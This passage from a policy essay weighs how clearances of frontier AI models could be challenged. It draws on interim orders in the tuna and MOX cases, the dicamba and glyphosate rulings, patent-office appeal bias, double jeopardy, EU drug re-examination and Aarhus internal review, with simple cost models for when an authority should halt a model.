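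By 18 votes to 4, the judges limited annual catches to the last agreed quotas: 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. Japan's experimental catch in 1999 would count against its quota. By 20 votes to 2, they barred further experimental catches unless the other countries agreed or the catch counted against the quota. Japan could therefore keep fishing commercially and lost only the extra catch that the other countries disputed. The order came 28 days after the request. The arbitrators revoked it a year later because they decided they had no jurisdiction over the case, but Japan had been under the restrictions until then.

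Ireland got much less from the same tribunal in 2001. The United Kingdom had authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide fuel (MOX) from material recovered from spent nuclear fuel. According to ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland said the plant would contribute to pollution of the sea. It wanted the authorisation suspended before the plant started up that December, because it thought starting the plant would be practically irreversible. The UK replied that the risk was negligible and that Ireland had not proved irreparable damage. It also promised that the plant would not lead to extra sea shipments of radioactive material before the following summer.

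The judges did not think the situation was urgent enough to suspend the authorisation in the short time before the arbitrators could act. They ordered the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks to the Irish Sea and work out measures to prevent pollution. The plant started up. Ireland eventually withdrew its claim after the Court of Justice held that it should not have taken the dispute outside the EU courts, and it never got a ruling on whether the authorisation was lawful.

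Both orders relied on caution, but the facts differed in ways that matter for AI. Every extra week of fishing removed tuna from a stock that all sides agreed was in trouble. In the plant case, the governments disagreed about whether there was any serious danger, and the British promise dealt with part of the alleged danger for the next few months. The request against the UK was also broader, since it would have kept a finished plant closed, whereas Japan lost some of its catch. The International Court of Justice was similarly unwilling to stop construction in Pulp Mills.

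Someone challenging an AI clearance should tie the harm to a date, such as the planned release of the weights, and ask for less than a complete halt. The developer could defeat the request by promising not to release the model before the ruling, but that promise might be most of what the challenger wanted. An order to share information could also be more useful in an AI case than it was to Ireland, if it gave the challenger the test records.

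### Three possible orders for one training run

In a hypothetical case, an authority clears a model on day 0 and the developer starts training it that day. A neighbouring state challenges the clearance on day 20, and the reviewer rules on interim measures on day 30. Training is due to end on day 90, and the developer plans to publish the weights on day 100. The reviewer decides the case on day 120.

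This timetable is optimistic. ITLOS took 28 days to rule on the tuna request, and at the same pace the interim order would come on day 48. The Commission may take 22 weeks, until day 174, just to answer a request for internal review.

Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $3 million in lost sales, and each day its computers sit idle costs another $2 million. If the model has the dangerous ability and its weights become public, it will do $10 billion of harm. If the developer instead keeps the finished model at a secure site until the ruling, there is a 2% chance that someone steals it and does the same harm. For simplicity, assume that the challenge succeeds only if the model really is dangerous.

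| Interim measure | What happens before the ruling | Cost if the challenge succeeds | Cost if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training ends on day 90 and the weights are public from day 100 | $10 billion, because nobody can recall the copies | Nothing |
| Ban on further scaling or release | Training ends on day 90 at the size the authority cleared, and the model stays at the secure site | $200 million on average, from the 2% chance of theft | $60 million, because release is 20 days late |
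| Full stop | Training stops on day 30, a third of the way through | Close to nothing, if the partly trained model is still harmless | $450 million, because release is 90 days late and the computers are idle for 90 days |

The best order depends on p, the probability that the challenge succeeds. A ban on scaling and release does less harm on average than no order if p × $9.8 billion is greater than (1 − p) × $60 million, which is true when p is above about 0.6%. A full stop does less harm on average than the ban only if p × $200 million is greater than (1 − p) × $390 million, which is true when p is above about 66%. Between those values, the ban does the least harm on average.

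The result depends on how well the developer protects its weights. If the chance of theft were 20%, a full stop would be the better order if p exceeded about 16%. A reviewer might therefore examine the developer's security before deciding whether training may continue.

The ban also works badly for some triggers. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research concerns what AI does inside the company, so keeping the model off the market would not prevent the harm. The order would have to restrict internal use as well. A full stop, however, may burden the developer less than the table suggests. A developer can save a model partway through training, use the computers for other work in the meantime, and resume training later.

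Having no interim measure would also be less dangerous if the developer had planned to offer the model only through its own servers. The reviewer could then order the developer to switch the model off on day 120, after 20 days of public use.

### What the reviewer can do after a successful challenge

A reviewer who finds a clearance faulty may cancel it, send it back for a new decision while it stays in force, or replace it with their own finding. American judges choose between the first two by weighing how serious the authority's error was against the disruption cancellation would cause. EU judges can annul a decision but preserve some of its effects, which may give the authority time to issue a new one. Replacement by the reviewer is rarer in disputes about technical risk, although Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can substitute its own decision for an agency's in many kinds of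 case.

Cancelling a finding that the trigger was not met may achieve little. If the law forbids training without a clearance, cancelling the clearance stops the run. But if the law requires a halt only after the authority finds that a model meets the trigger, cancellation leaves the model with no finding, and the developer can continue until the authority makes a new one. Under such a law, a challenger would also need an interim order halting the model, or a rule that imposes a temporary halt when a finding is cancelled.

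### Dicamba's approvals and the stocks left on farms

The weedkiller dicamba tends to drift, sometimes for a mile or more, and it damages many plants besides weeds. In 2016 the EPA approved new versions for spraying over growing soybeans and cotton that Monsanto had genetically modified to tolerate it. The EPA expected the label restrictions to "eliminate any offsite exposures". During the 2017 season, state officials investigated 2,708 complaints of damage, and university scientists estimated that drifting dicamba had harmed about 3.6 million acres of soybeans, or 4% of the American crop.

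Farming and environmental groups challenged the EPA's 2016 approvals of dicamba. The EPA extended the approvals for two years in a new decision before the court ruled, so the court dismissed the case as moot. The groups sued again in January 2019 and won on 3 June 2020. Judge Fletcher's opinion for the appeals court, *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), held that the EPA had understated some risks and ignored others. The agency had declined to estimate how much damage dicamba had done, and had overlooked evidence that even conscientious farmers found the label's restrictions difficult or impossible to follow.

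The judges cancelled the approvals immediately, in the middle of the spraying season. Most sales became illegal that day, but US pesticide law doesn't prohibit using an unregistered pesticide, and it requires farmers to follow a label only while the product is registered. EPA's *Final Cancellation Order for Three Dicamba Products* (2020) points out that the ruling alone would have left farmers free to spray the dicamba they already had without the label's restrictions.

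The EPA estimated that about 4 million gallons of the herbicides could be in the supply chain. After considering factors including the money farmers had spent and the difficulty of disposal, it let farmers use their existing stock until 31 July if they followed the old label. That allowed them to finish spraying, according to Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Ninth Circuit Vacates EPA's Approval of Three Dicamba-Based Herbicides*. The groups asked the court to stop this use, but the court refused.

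In October 2020 the EPA approved dicamba for these crops again, this time for five years. A federal court in Arizona cancelled those approvals in February 2024 because the EPA had not given the public a proper chance to comment. The agency again let farmers use existing stocks that season, and in February 2026 it approved the product for two more seasons. The groups had won twice in court but had kept dicamba off growing soybeans and cotton for only one full season, 2025.

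Copies of a model that customers already run are like the dicamba already on farms. A drafter should specify whether customers may keep using these copies after a reviewer cancels the clearance, and for how long. The conditions attached to the clearance should also stay in force after the cancellation. Otherwise, a successful challenge could release the developer from a duty to monitor the model or filter dangerous requests while the model was still running.

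### A cancer finding cancelled while the product stayed on sale

In June 2022, two years after the dicamba ruling, the same appeals court decided NRDC v EPA, a challenge to the agency's review of glyphosate. The EPA periodically reassesses registered pesticides, and in January 2020 it had issued an interim decision based partly on its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The judges found that this conclusion lacked substantial evidence and did not follow the EPA's own guidelines for assessing cancer risk. They cancelled the part of the decision on human health.

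By contrast, they sent the part on ecological risk back to the EPA without cancelling it and gave the agency until 1 October to produce a new version. That part included measures against spray drift, so cancelling it might have reduced protection.

The EPA said it could not finish in time, and in September 2022 it withdrew the whole interim decision but said its scientific view of glyphosate and cancer had not changed. Glyphosate stayed on sale throughout because the groups had contested the reassessment, not the product registrations. Like the Commission after it lost to Aurelia Stiftung, the EPA could leave the criticised reasoning uncorrected for years without taking any product off the market.

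A challenger to an AI finding could likewise win without any practical effect. Suppose a developer gets a licence to run a model, and the authority later retests the model and finds it still below the trigger. Cancelling the second finding would not affect the licence unless the law made the licence depend on that finding.

### When a clearance blocks claims for damages

People who think an authority wrongly cleared a product can sometimes sue the manufacturer after the product harms them. These lawsuits don't prevent the first injuries, but they make a dangerous product expensive to sell. Monsanto has settled more than 100,000 claims over Roundup for about $11 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). On 25 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled out the most successful kind of claim.

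John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years. He argued that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered whether federal pesticide law blocks a claim about a missing label warning "where EPA has not required the warning". The court decided by seven votes to two that the law does block such a claim.

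The statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the manufacturer must use the label the EPA has approved and cannot change it without permission, so a jury that demands a cancer warning is adding a requirement. Durnell argued that Missouri law and the federal statute both simply require adequate warnings. The majority found this far too general because the EPA had decided which warnings this particular product needed.

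Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought that an approved label could still be inadequate. The federal ban on misleading or incomplete labels still applies after approval, and in her view a state may enforce an equivalent duty. In one of her examples, described in Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026), the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 that did not warn that the container could leak. The EPA later discovered the problem and penalised Monsanto for the missing warning, even though the company had used the approved label. The example shows that approvals can be wrong, though the majority could answer that the EPA itself corrected this one.

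The ruling covers claims that depend on the label. The majority expressly left open other grounds for liability, such as a user's claim that the product's design was defective. The Regulatory Review expects little effect beyond pesticide labels, because the case depended on one provision of one statute. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies to rely on the ruling under other statutes with similar wording. Both may be right, because the majority drew on an earlier ruling about medical devices, which have a comparable approval system and almost the same clause, but did not hold that every federal safety approval blocks state claims.

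Someone who doubts the EPA's judgement on the label mostly has to go back to the EPA. The majority noted that manufacturers must report new safety information, that the agency can ask for more, and that members of the public can petition it. The 2022 ruling against the EPA's cancer conclusion did not help Durnell, because that ruling had left the approved label in place.

An AI law with a similar clause could let a clearance block state claims that a developer should have warned users about a dangerous ability. Drafters who want to preserve those claims would have to say so precisely. The pesticide statute provides that registration is no defence to an offence under it, and Durnell relied on this, but the majority held that the provision does not apply to state lawsuits. If drafters want clearances to block such lawsuits, they have a stronger reason to allow reverse appeals, since people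 who doubt a finding would otherwise have to persuade the authority that made it.

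## Whether appeal rights that run only against halts bias the system

A law that lets an authority halt an AI project will probably let the developer appeal, since few legislatures would leave a company without a remedy against an order that costs it millions of dollars a day. Drafters would have to provide separately for appeals against clearances, and they may not. If they don't, developers could contest halts but nobody could contest clearances. The EU AI Act comes close to this, because only a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation.

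A right to appeal only halts could favour clearances in three ways. Appeals would correct wrongful halts but not wrongful clearances. An authority that dislikes being overturned might order fewer halts. And because reviewers would rule only on halts, their decisions could gradually narrow the trigger. The first effect follows almost automatically from the rule, but the other two depend on how officials and judges behave. Most of the evidence on their behaviour comes from American patents.

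### Mistakes that appeals leave in place

Suppose an authority examines 100 models, 20 of which have reached the trigger, and misjudges one in ten in each group. It wrongly clears 2 models and wrongly halts 8. The developers of those 8 appeal, and 6 win. The authority has no bias, and the appeals raise the number of correct results from 90 to 96, but wrongful clearances rise from a fifth of the mistakes to half.

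If a wrongful halt does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful clearance does 9, the developers' appeals prevented 6 units of harm. Correcting one of the two wrongful clearances would have prevented 9.

Letting the losing side appeal is an efficient way to find mistakes. Shavell (2010), an economist of law at Harvard, explains that disappointed litigants are likely to know whether a court may have made a legal error, and a right of appeal lets society use that knowledge to choose which cases a higher court reconsiders. In a 1995 article, he showed how the cost of appealing can separate good appeals from bad ones. Suppose a win is worth $100,000, and an appellant wins 80% of the time if the court made an error but 10% of the time if it did not. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to someone who knows of an error, and $10,000 to someone who knows there was none. If appealing costs $30,000, only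 those who know of an error will appeal.

A reviewer can learn very little from a halted AI developer's decision to appeal, because the developer would appeal almost every halt, right or wrong. If the halt will cost it $200 million, even a 5% chance of winning is worth $10 million, which is more than most appeals cost. A nonprofit that contests a clearance pays its own costs and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so it will probably bring only cases it believes in. It may still be mistaken, and the people who know most about a wrongful clearance work for the developer that was cleared.

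### How fear of being overturned changes the decision

If the harm from a wrongful clearance (W = 9) is nine times the harm from a wrongful halt (H = 1), the authority should halt once the probability p that a model has reached the trigger passes 10%, as in the earlier comparison with merger law.

Now suppose that officials lose time, money and reputation when a reviewer overturns a wrongful halt. Call the cost they expect from this A. They will order a halt only if

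pW > (1 − p)(H + A),

which means that p must exceed (H + A)/(H + A + W). If A is 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. A model with a 15% chance of having reached the trigger would now go ahead, although clearing it risks 1.35 units of harm and halting it only 0.85.

The obvious remedy is to let outsiders appeal clearances. Officials would then also expect a loss, B, from each wrongful clearance, and would order a halt if p(W + B) > (1 − p)(H + A).

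| What officials expect | A | B | Probability at which they halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost from being overturned | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| A cost for wrongful halts only | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| The same cost for both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| A cost in proportion to the harm | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The same large cost for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 37% |

If A and B are equal, the threshold still rises, because the harms are unequal. Adding 1 to each harm changes the ratio from 1 to 9 to 2 to 10, which raises the threshold from 10% to about 17%. The more officials fear being overturned, the closer the ratio gets to 1 to 1 and the threshold to 50%. The threshold stays at 10% only if B is nine times A, the same ratio as the harms.

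Even equal appeal rights would probably not put equal pressure on the official. Suppose developers contest 90% of wrongful halts and win half of those cases, while outsiders contest 10% of wrongful clearances and win 30%. An official who wrongly halts a model then has a 45% chance of being overturned, against 3% for wrongly clearing one. If each reversal hurts the official equally and A is 1, B is about 0.07 and the threshold stays at about 18%. The outsiders' right would still be worth having because it corrects some mistakes, but it would hardly change how the authority decides.

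### Where the model could mislead

The size of the bias depends heavily on how much officials care about the harm itself, and the calculation assumes they give it full weight. If they give W and H only a tenth of their full weight but count all of A, the threshold rises to 55%, and they will clear some models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. Appeals also take time and money when the authority wins. If defending any halt adds 0.5 to its losses, the original threshold of 18% becomes 23%.

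If appeals quickly undo wrongful halts, those halts do less harm, and a conscientious authority can order them more freely. The model leaves out this effect, which counteracts the fear of being overturned. If appeals halve the harm, so that H is 0.5, officials without that fear should have a halting threshold of about 5%. If A is also 0.5, the two effects cancel out and the threshold returns to 10%. A one-way right therefore makes an authority too lenient only if officials' fear of being overturned outweighs the harm that appeals prevent.

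The bias also depends heavily on what the reviewer asks. If W is nine times H, an authority acts sensibly in halting every model with a 20% chance of having reached the trigger, even though four out of five of those models will turn out to be below it. A reviewer who retests them and counts each one below the trigger as a mistake will punish the authority for being properly cautious. If the reviewer instead asks whether the authority had good grounds to put the probability above 10%, a sensible halt will pass review and A will be close to zero. The reviewer could still lift the halt because of the new test, without finding that the authority had made a mistake. Drafters might reduce the bias more this way than by giving both sides equal appeal rights.

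### Why the US patent office may grant too much

*Patent Inflation* (Masur, 2011) describes an agency that seems to behave as the model predicts. Inventors could appeal to the Federal Circuit, a specialised court, if the US Patent and Trademark Office refused their applications, but a grant left no losing party to appeal. A competitor could dispute the patent later in an infringement suit, but courts typically decided those cases 8.6 years after the grant. By then the officials responsible had usually left, and the office was not a party to the suit.

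In Masur's account, the patent office's managers have a personal stake in avoiding appeals but little in exactly where the law draws the line. Litigation uses up fee income that could pay for examiners, and a defeat hurts the managers' reputations, while bad patents mostly hurt people outside the office. The managers' safest course is therefore to grant any application that some panel of judges might allow, while refusing enough of the outlandish ones to avoid trouble with Congress.

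The Federal Circuit reversed the patent office in about 11.8% of appeals between 1997 and 2010, compared with roughly 20% for appeals in civil cases. The lower rate is consistent with an office that refuses only hopeless applications, but also with one that applies the law well, so it cannot show whether one-sided appeal rights bias the office's decisions.

Other scholars agreed that the office granted too many patents but often blamed its funding, or a bonus system that rewarded examiners for granting them. Some later evidence supports such explanations. In 2017 Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman reported that examiners granted more applications after promotions that cut the time they had for each one. Fear of appeals may have contributed too. But an AI authority with too few testers could come to favour clearances even if no developer went to court.

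### An agency that kept risking defeat

Rai, a senior official at the patent office in 2009 and 2010, objected in *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?* (2011) that Masur had overestimated how much the office's leaders feared the court. If they had wanted above all to avoid defeats, they would have given way after the first one. But the office lost a case about gene patents in 1993 and made its argument again in 1995. It also lost a software case in 1989 and fought another in 1994. In the second software case, its leaders even enlarged an internal appeal panel to make sure it refused the patent.

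The patent office also had reasons to refuse patents. Strict rules reduced its workload by discouraging dubious applications. In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) worried that patents on gene fragments of unknown function would obstruct research. The patent office adopted stricter guidelines under pressure from the NIH, and the Federal Circuit upheld the resulting approach in 2005.

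Masur replied in *Inflation Indicators* that two defeats in a field do not amount to defiance. He argued that an office with thousands of examiners cannot change its practices quickly, and that it was already granting many gene and software patents before the second defeat in each field. He agreed that outside pressure could make the office stricter, and said his theory allowed for this.

Masur is more convincing on the gene and software cases, because the patents the office was granting at the time are better evidence of its policy than a few lawsuits. But a theory is hard to test if it fits both an office that avoids defeats and one that seeks them. Rai's evidence at least suggests that fear of being overturned is one of several motives, and that a determined outside body can override it.

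### Whether rulings on refusals change the law

Masur also claims, more ambitiously, that one-way appeals changed patent law as well as the office's decisions. Because the office grants nearly every plausible application, the refusals that reach the court mostly concern inventions beyond the current limits. The judges usually uphold those refusals under existing law, which leaves the law unchanged. But judges differ greatly. In one set of cases, the share of votes that individual judges cast in favour of a patent's validity ranged from 33% to 76%. Occasionally an applicant draws a generous three-judge panel, which allows the patent and sets a precedent. The office then relaxes its own standard to stay clear of the new limit, and the next appeals concern inventions beyond that limit.

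The drift stops when the second most generous judge will go no further, because a panel needs two votes. It should be much weaker in a court where all the judges hear every case together, because the median judge then decides.

An AI trigger could narrow in a similar way. Suppose it covers any model that can break into a hardened network "with the tools a skilled attacker would have". A halted developer persuades one panel that this excludes tools costing more than $100,000. Another developer persuades a different panel that it excludes further training of the model. After each ruling, the authority stops using the excluded method in its tests. No outsider can bring a case that would lead a panel to read the words more broadly. The few companies that build the most advanced models would appear before the reviewer repeatedly, so they could also appeal their strongest cases and drop those likely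 to set a precedent against them.

In *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, Ouellette (2011) checked whether this had happened in patent law. She collected 324 Federal Circuit rulings on patentability from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010. Only 25 reversed or set aside a refusal by the patent office, even counting refusals made when it re-examined an existing patent. None of the 25 changed the law much, and later courts and commentators cited them less, an average of 70 times each against 149 for all the rulings.

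Masur answered that his theory predicts few reversals, since the office tries to avoid them, and that what matters is whether they push the law in one direction. He noted that reversals made up about 13% of the Federal Circuit cases in the patentability section of a leading textbook but under 8% of Ouellette's sample, so the textbook's authors seemed to find them unusually important. This is thin support because it rests on ten cases. Rai's gene and software examples are better evidence that reversals can expand the law, but only for those fields.

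Ouellette suspected another cause, the standard of proof in infringement suits, where a court must uphold a patent unless clear and convincing evidence shows that it is invalid. A patent that is probably invalid can therefore survive, and the patent office may later treat it as an example of what deserves a patent. Masur doubted that judges apply the stricter standard as consistently as that explanation requires.

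If Ouellette is right, letting outsiders appeal AI clearances could also weaken a trigger. A reviewer who looks only for gross error will uphold some clearances that rest on poor tests. The authority may then cite those rulings as approval of the tests, even though the reviewer found only that the tests contained no gross error. To prevent this, the reviewer could state in each ruling that upholding a clearance does not endorse the tests behind it.

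### What happened when challengers got more rights

Masur recommended a procedure in which outsiders could contest patents before the patent office and, if they lost, appeal to the Federal Circuit. A limited version already existed, but hardly anyone used it, and Congress created a stronger one in 2011. Masur expected little change, because a challenger who lost would still be barred from raising the same arguments in later litigation. Challengers used the new procedure more than he expected, and within a few years they were filing more than a thousand petitions annually.

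The new right did not end complaints about patent quality. *A New Approach to Patent Reform* (Freilich, Meurer and colleagues, 2024) describes low-quality patents as a "tenacious and harmful crisis". One possible reason is that a thousand petitions a year reach only a small fraction of the patents granted, which numbered more than 240,000 in 2010. The office can also decline to open a review, and courts generally cannot overturn that refusal. In 2025 it began declining far more petitions. An AI law that let outsiders appeal clearances would also need to let them appeal a refusal to hear their case, or the authority could avoid scrutiny by refusing to hear cases.

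The law has contracted as well as expanded. In Masur's main example, the patent office at first refused to let inventors patent a business method by running it on an ordinary computer. In July 2009, with the law still unclear, it began granting such patents. Five years later, in Alice v CLS Bank, the US Supreme Court held that using an ordinary computer does not make an abstract idea patentable, and courts went on to strike down many software patents. The case began when CLS Bank, which faced a possible infringement claim, sued to have Alice's patents declared invalid. The correction therefore came through a challenge to patents the office had granted, which a one-way appeal right would prevent.

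### Why criminal courts accept a one-way right

The most familiar one-way appeal right protects people accused of crimes. In the United States, the government normally cannot appeal an acquittal because the Constitution forbids a second trial for the same offence. *Chapter 16 Appeals* explains that this is why convicted defendants bring the vast majority of criminal appeals. Djukic describes a similar bar on prosecution appeals against jury acquittals in England and Wales, and contrasts common-law countries with civil-law ones such as France and Germany, where prosecutors can generally appeal.

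The usual defence of allowing appeals only against convictions is that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times worse, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A rule that makes judges more reluctant to convict is then consistent with the law's high standard of proof. But if W = 9 and H = 1, an AI authority should halt even when the probability that the trigger was met is fairly low, and a right to appeal only against halts makes it more reluctant to do so.

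The other reasons for protecting defendants apply only partly to AI developers. A prosecutor has the resources of the state, while the accused is often poor and may lose their freedom. The developer of a leading model may have far more money and expertise than the authority testing it, and a halt is neither a punishment nor a finding of guilt. Masur adds that an acquitted defendant gains no new rights against other people, whereas someone who wins a patent can use it against competitors who had no part in the proceedings. Clearing a model likewise exposes outsiders to a risk they had no chance to dispute.

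A developer has a fair claim not to face the same accusation for ever. It needs to know when it can rely on a clearance, and a government might use repeated reviews to harass a company it dislikes. But even in criminal law, acquittals are not always final. *Comparative Double Jeopardy* (2026) argues that the many exceptions weaken the protection against retrial. In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal can quash an acquittal for murder and certain other serious crimes if new and compelling evidence appears and a retrial would be in the interests of justice. A similar exception for AI could let a challenger reopen a clearance by demonstrating the dangerous ability, but not by making a new argument about the old tests.

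One-way appeals may not help the side that has them. *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?* (Khanna, 2001) treats the idea that they must benefit defendants as a first impression that needs checking against the incentives they create. A prosecutor who gets only one chance may prepare more thoroughly for it. An AI authority might also test more thoroughly before granting a clearance if it cared about the outcome and knew that nobody could correct a mistaken one.

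One-way appeals may also mislead judges about what a typical case looks like, as Stith (1990) argued in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases*, according to Masur's summary. A reviewer of AI findings who saw only halts would never see a model that the authority had wrongly cleared. This seems likely to distort the reviewer's view of the authority, but the direction is uncertain. After overturning several halts, the reviewer might conclude that the authority was usually too cautious. If most halts turned out to be justified, the reviewer might instead trust the authority too much and uphold bad halts.

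### Second opinions on medicines in Europe

Drug approval also has a one-way appeal right. The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines advises the European Commission on whether to authorise a new drug. A company that receives an unfavourable opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination, and 60 days from receiving the opinion to give its reasons. The committee appoints a new lead assessor and has another 60 days to decide, using only the data that existed at the time of its first opinion. Patients, doctors and rival companies have no right to demand a re-examination of a favourable opinion.

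Two Alzheimer's drugs won approval this way. In July 2024 the committee advised against lecanemab, because it thought the modest slowing of the disease did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. That November, after a re-examination, it recommended the drug for people with no more than one copy of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk. Swelling had affected 8.9% of treated patients in this narrower group, compared with 12.6% in the wider one. The committee advised against donanemab in March 2025 and recommended it for a similarly restricted group in July. The Commission authorised both drugs that year.

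Companies also lose. In January and October 2024, the committee confirmed its advice not to renew the authorisation of ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Biogen withdrew its application for aducanumab, another Alzheimer's drug, in 2022 after asking for a re-examination.

A few prominent cases are not enough to calculate a reversal rate, and even a complete count would not measure bias. The committee approved lecanemab and donanemab for fewer people than the companies had first proposed, so its earlier and later opinions could both have been right. Companies also choose which refusals to contest, and some withdraw an application before the committee can refuse it. A high reversal rate could mean that the committee was too strict at first or too lenient later. Detecting a bias towards approval would also require knowing how many favourable opinions would fail a similar review.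 Before authorising lecanemab, the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information, and the committee kept its favourable opinion, but this one check does not show whether other favourable opinions would survive a review.

The committee's treatment of the two Alzheimer's drugs also gives some reason to doubt that the prospect of re-examination deters it from refusing drugs. Four months after reversing its refusal of lecanemab, it refused donanemab, which works in a similar way and carries similar risks. This may be because the committee reviews its own opinions, so a reversal doesn't mean losing in an outside court. In the model, A may be very small. An AI authority whose own staff reconsidered its halts might likewise feel little pressure to avoid halting, though developers would trust the review less.

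### Pressures that could outweigh appeals

Officials who approve dangerous things can expect blame, whether or not anyone has a right to appeal. A drug regulator that approves a medicine which kills people may face hearings and bad press, while patients who die waiting for a good medicine rarely make the news. Fear of blame acts like B in the model. If officials expected blame worth 9 units for each wrongful clearance, that blame would exactly cancel an A of 1.

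An AI authority might feel this fear less. Doctors can often identify the drug a patient took, but victims of an AI model may be unable to trace the harm to a clearance. Publishing each clearance and the main test results would make the harm easier to trace and so give the authority more reason to be cautious, even if nobody appealed.

Political pressure could easily matter more than either blame or appeals. A government that believes it is in a race with a rival may appoint officials who dislike halts, or cut the budget of an authority that orders them. A right of appeal for outsiders would do little about that, although a court might at least expose a clearance with no evidence behind it. Pressure can also favour caution, as it did with the gene-fragment guidelines. A national cybersecurity agency or a central bank, which would have to deal with the consequences of a wrongful clearance,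 might press an AI authority as the National Institutes of Health pressed the patent office.

One-way appeals also cannot explain leniency when a company decides for itself whether its model has reached a trigger. The company has no reason to fear reversal because nobody overturns its halts, and its reasons for clearing a model are mainly commercial.

Reviewers might correct for the cases they never see. A judge who knew that only halts reached the court could deliberately read the trigger more broadly, or refuse to treat a developer's victory as a precedent. Masur thought patent judges were unlikely to be doing this, because they would first have to notice the drift and recognise its cause. Random sampling could help an AI reviewer do both. Masur suggested that Congress could ask a panel of experts to assess a random sample of granted patents, and AI clearances could be checked the same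 way. If independent testers found the dangerous ability in 5 of 50 randomly chosen cleared models, the reviewer would have direct evidence of mistaken clearances, which developers have no reason to appeal.

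## The costs of allowing these challenges and the rules that limit them

People who care little about safety could also use a right to contest clearances. A rival laboratory could use it to delay a competitor or learn how its model works. Developers might never know when they could rely on a clearance, and reviewers might get more cases than they could handle. An authority tired of defending its clearances might start halting safe models. Older systems for contesting decisions give some support to all of these fears but also suggest ways to reduce the harm.

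### Rivals with a reason to delay

American drug companies have used safety objections against competitors. Anyone can petition the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and makers of brand-name drugs have often asked it to require more tests before approving a generic. In 2016 the legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti reported that the agency had rejected 92% of such petitions between 2011 and 2015. Even a petition with no chance of success can be profitable if it keeps a generic off the market for a few weeks.

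Congress had already tried to discourage this in 2007. Since then, the FDA may not delay approval of a generic drug because of a pending petition unless it decides that public health requires the delay. Petitioners must also disclose who is paying them and certify that they have included unfavourable information. Companies kept filing petitions, but filing one no longer guarantees a delay.

The same rule would suit AI. A rival would gain most if any challenge automatically suspended the clearance, and much less if a reviewer had to see an arguable case first. A drafter could also exclude rivals completely, as the Aarhus Regulation did until 2023 by admitting only environmental groups, but that would lose useful evidence. Few people know more about elicitation than the staff of other frontier laboratories, and a developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model would have good reason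 to suspect a similar ability in a competitor's.

The rules could let rivals send their test results to the authority or to a qualifying group, but not bring a challenge themselves. Rivals would then have no right to see the developer's records, which would address much of the concern about trade secrets. Groups would have to disclose their funding, because a company could otherwise pay a nonprofit to act for it. The outside experts who see the records might later work for a competitor. A temporary ban on such jobs would help, but would also discourage some of the few people able to do the work.

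### When a developer can rely on a clearance

A developer may commit billions of dollars to computers and customers because an authority has cleared its model. Under the EU's internal review procedure, it could then wait years to learn whether that clearance was secure. A 2019 European Commission staff report found that the court stage alone generally lasted two to four years. A short deadline for filing challenges does little to limit this uncertainty if the reviewer has no deadline.

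A clearance could not be permanent, even if the procedure for challenging it were fast. If someone demonstrates the dangerous ability seven months later, the developer should not be able to keep offering the model merely because the filing period ended after two months. But the law could exempt the developer from penalties for what it did while the clearance stood, provided it had not withheld evidence. The law could also give the developer a fixed period to move customers to another model, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

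### How many challenges to expect

The EU's 2021 reform, which opened internal review to general measures, is a useful test of whether wider access leads to a large increase in cases. Dukarm counted 127 requests to the Commission by 18 February 2026, 79 of them filed after the reform (*The 'Aarhus Action for Annulment' or 'Climate Change Litigation Beyond Plaumann?'*).

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
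|---|---|---|
| Requests to the Commission | 48 in about 14 years | 79 in a little over 4 years |
| Average per year | About 3 | About 18 |
| Inadmissible requests | About 80%, wholly or partly, up to the end of 2020 | Roughly as many as the Commission rejected on substance |
| Acts the Commission changed, suspended or withdrew after a request | None | None by August 2025 |

Requests therefore became more than five times as frequent, but the rate did not keep rising. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports 69 requests between December 2021 and July 2025, so groups filed only about ten more in the next seven months. The extension to individuals in 2023 has added very few requests. Dukarm mentions two such requests, both made by Sámi reindeer-herding communities in Sweden jointly with an environmental group.

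Eighteen requests a year is manageable for an institution as large as the Commission. Its 2019 report estimated that it had adopted about 1,700 environment-related acts since 2006, or roughly 130 a year. At that pace, it would receive about one request for every seven acts. The requests are not spread evenly, though. Its register lists five separate requests against the 2023 renewal of glyphosate and ten about national energy and climate plans. The Commission asks groups with identical claims to file together, and it answered eleven requests about mining and raw-materials projects in a single reply.

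Before the reform, a high proportion of requests were inadmissible. The main reason, according to the Council of the EU's text of the reform, was the rule that excluded general measures. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that groups were wasting the Commission's time, since they may have had good arguments that nobody examined.

The lack of success is harder to interpret. Martins (2025), writing for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, doubts that the procedure is effective, since no request had led the Commission to change an act. The Commission could answer that its acts were lawful. By 2019, groups had challenged 20 of its replies in court and won the annulment of one. But in November and December 2025 the EU courts annulled, at least in part, its rejections of requests about glyphosate, boscalid, dimoxystrobin and cypermethrin, so a rejection by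 the Commission does not prove that a request was frivolous.

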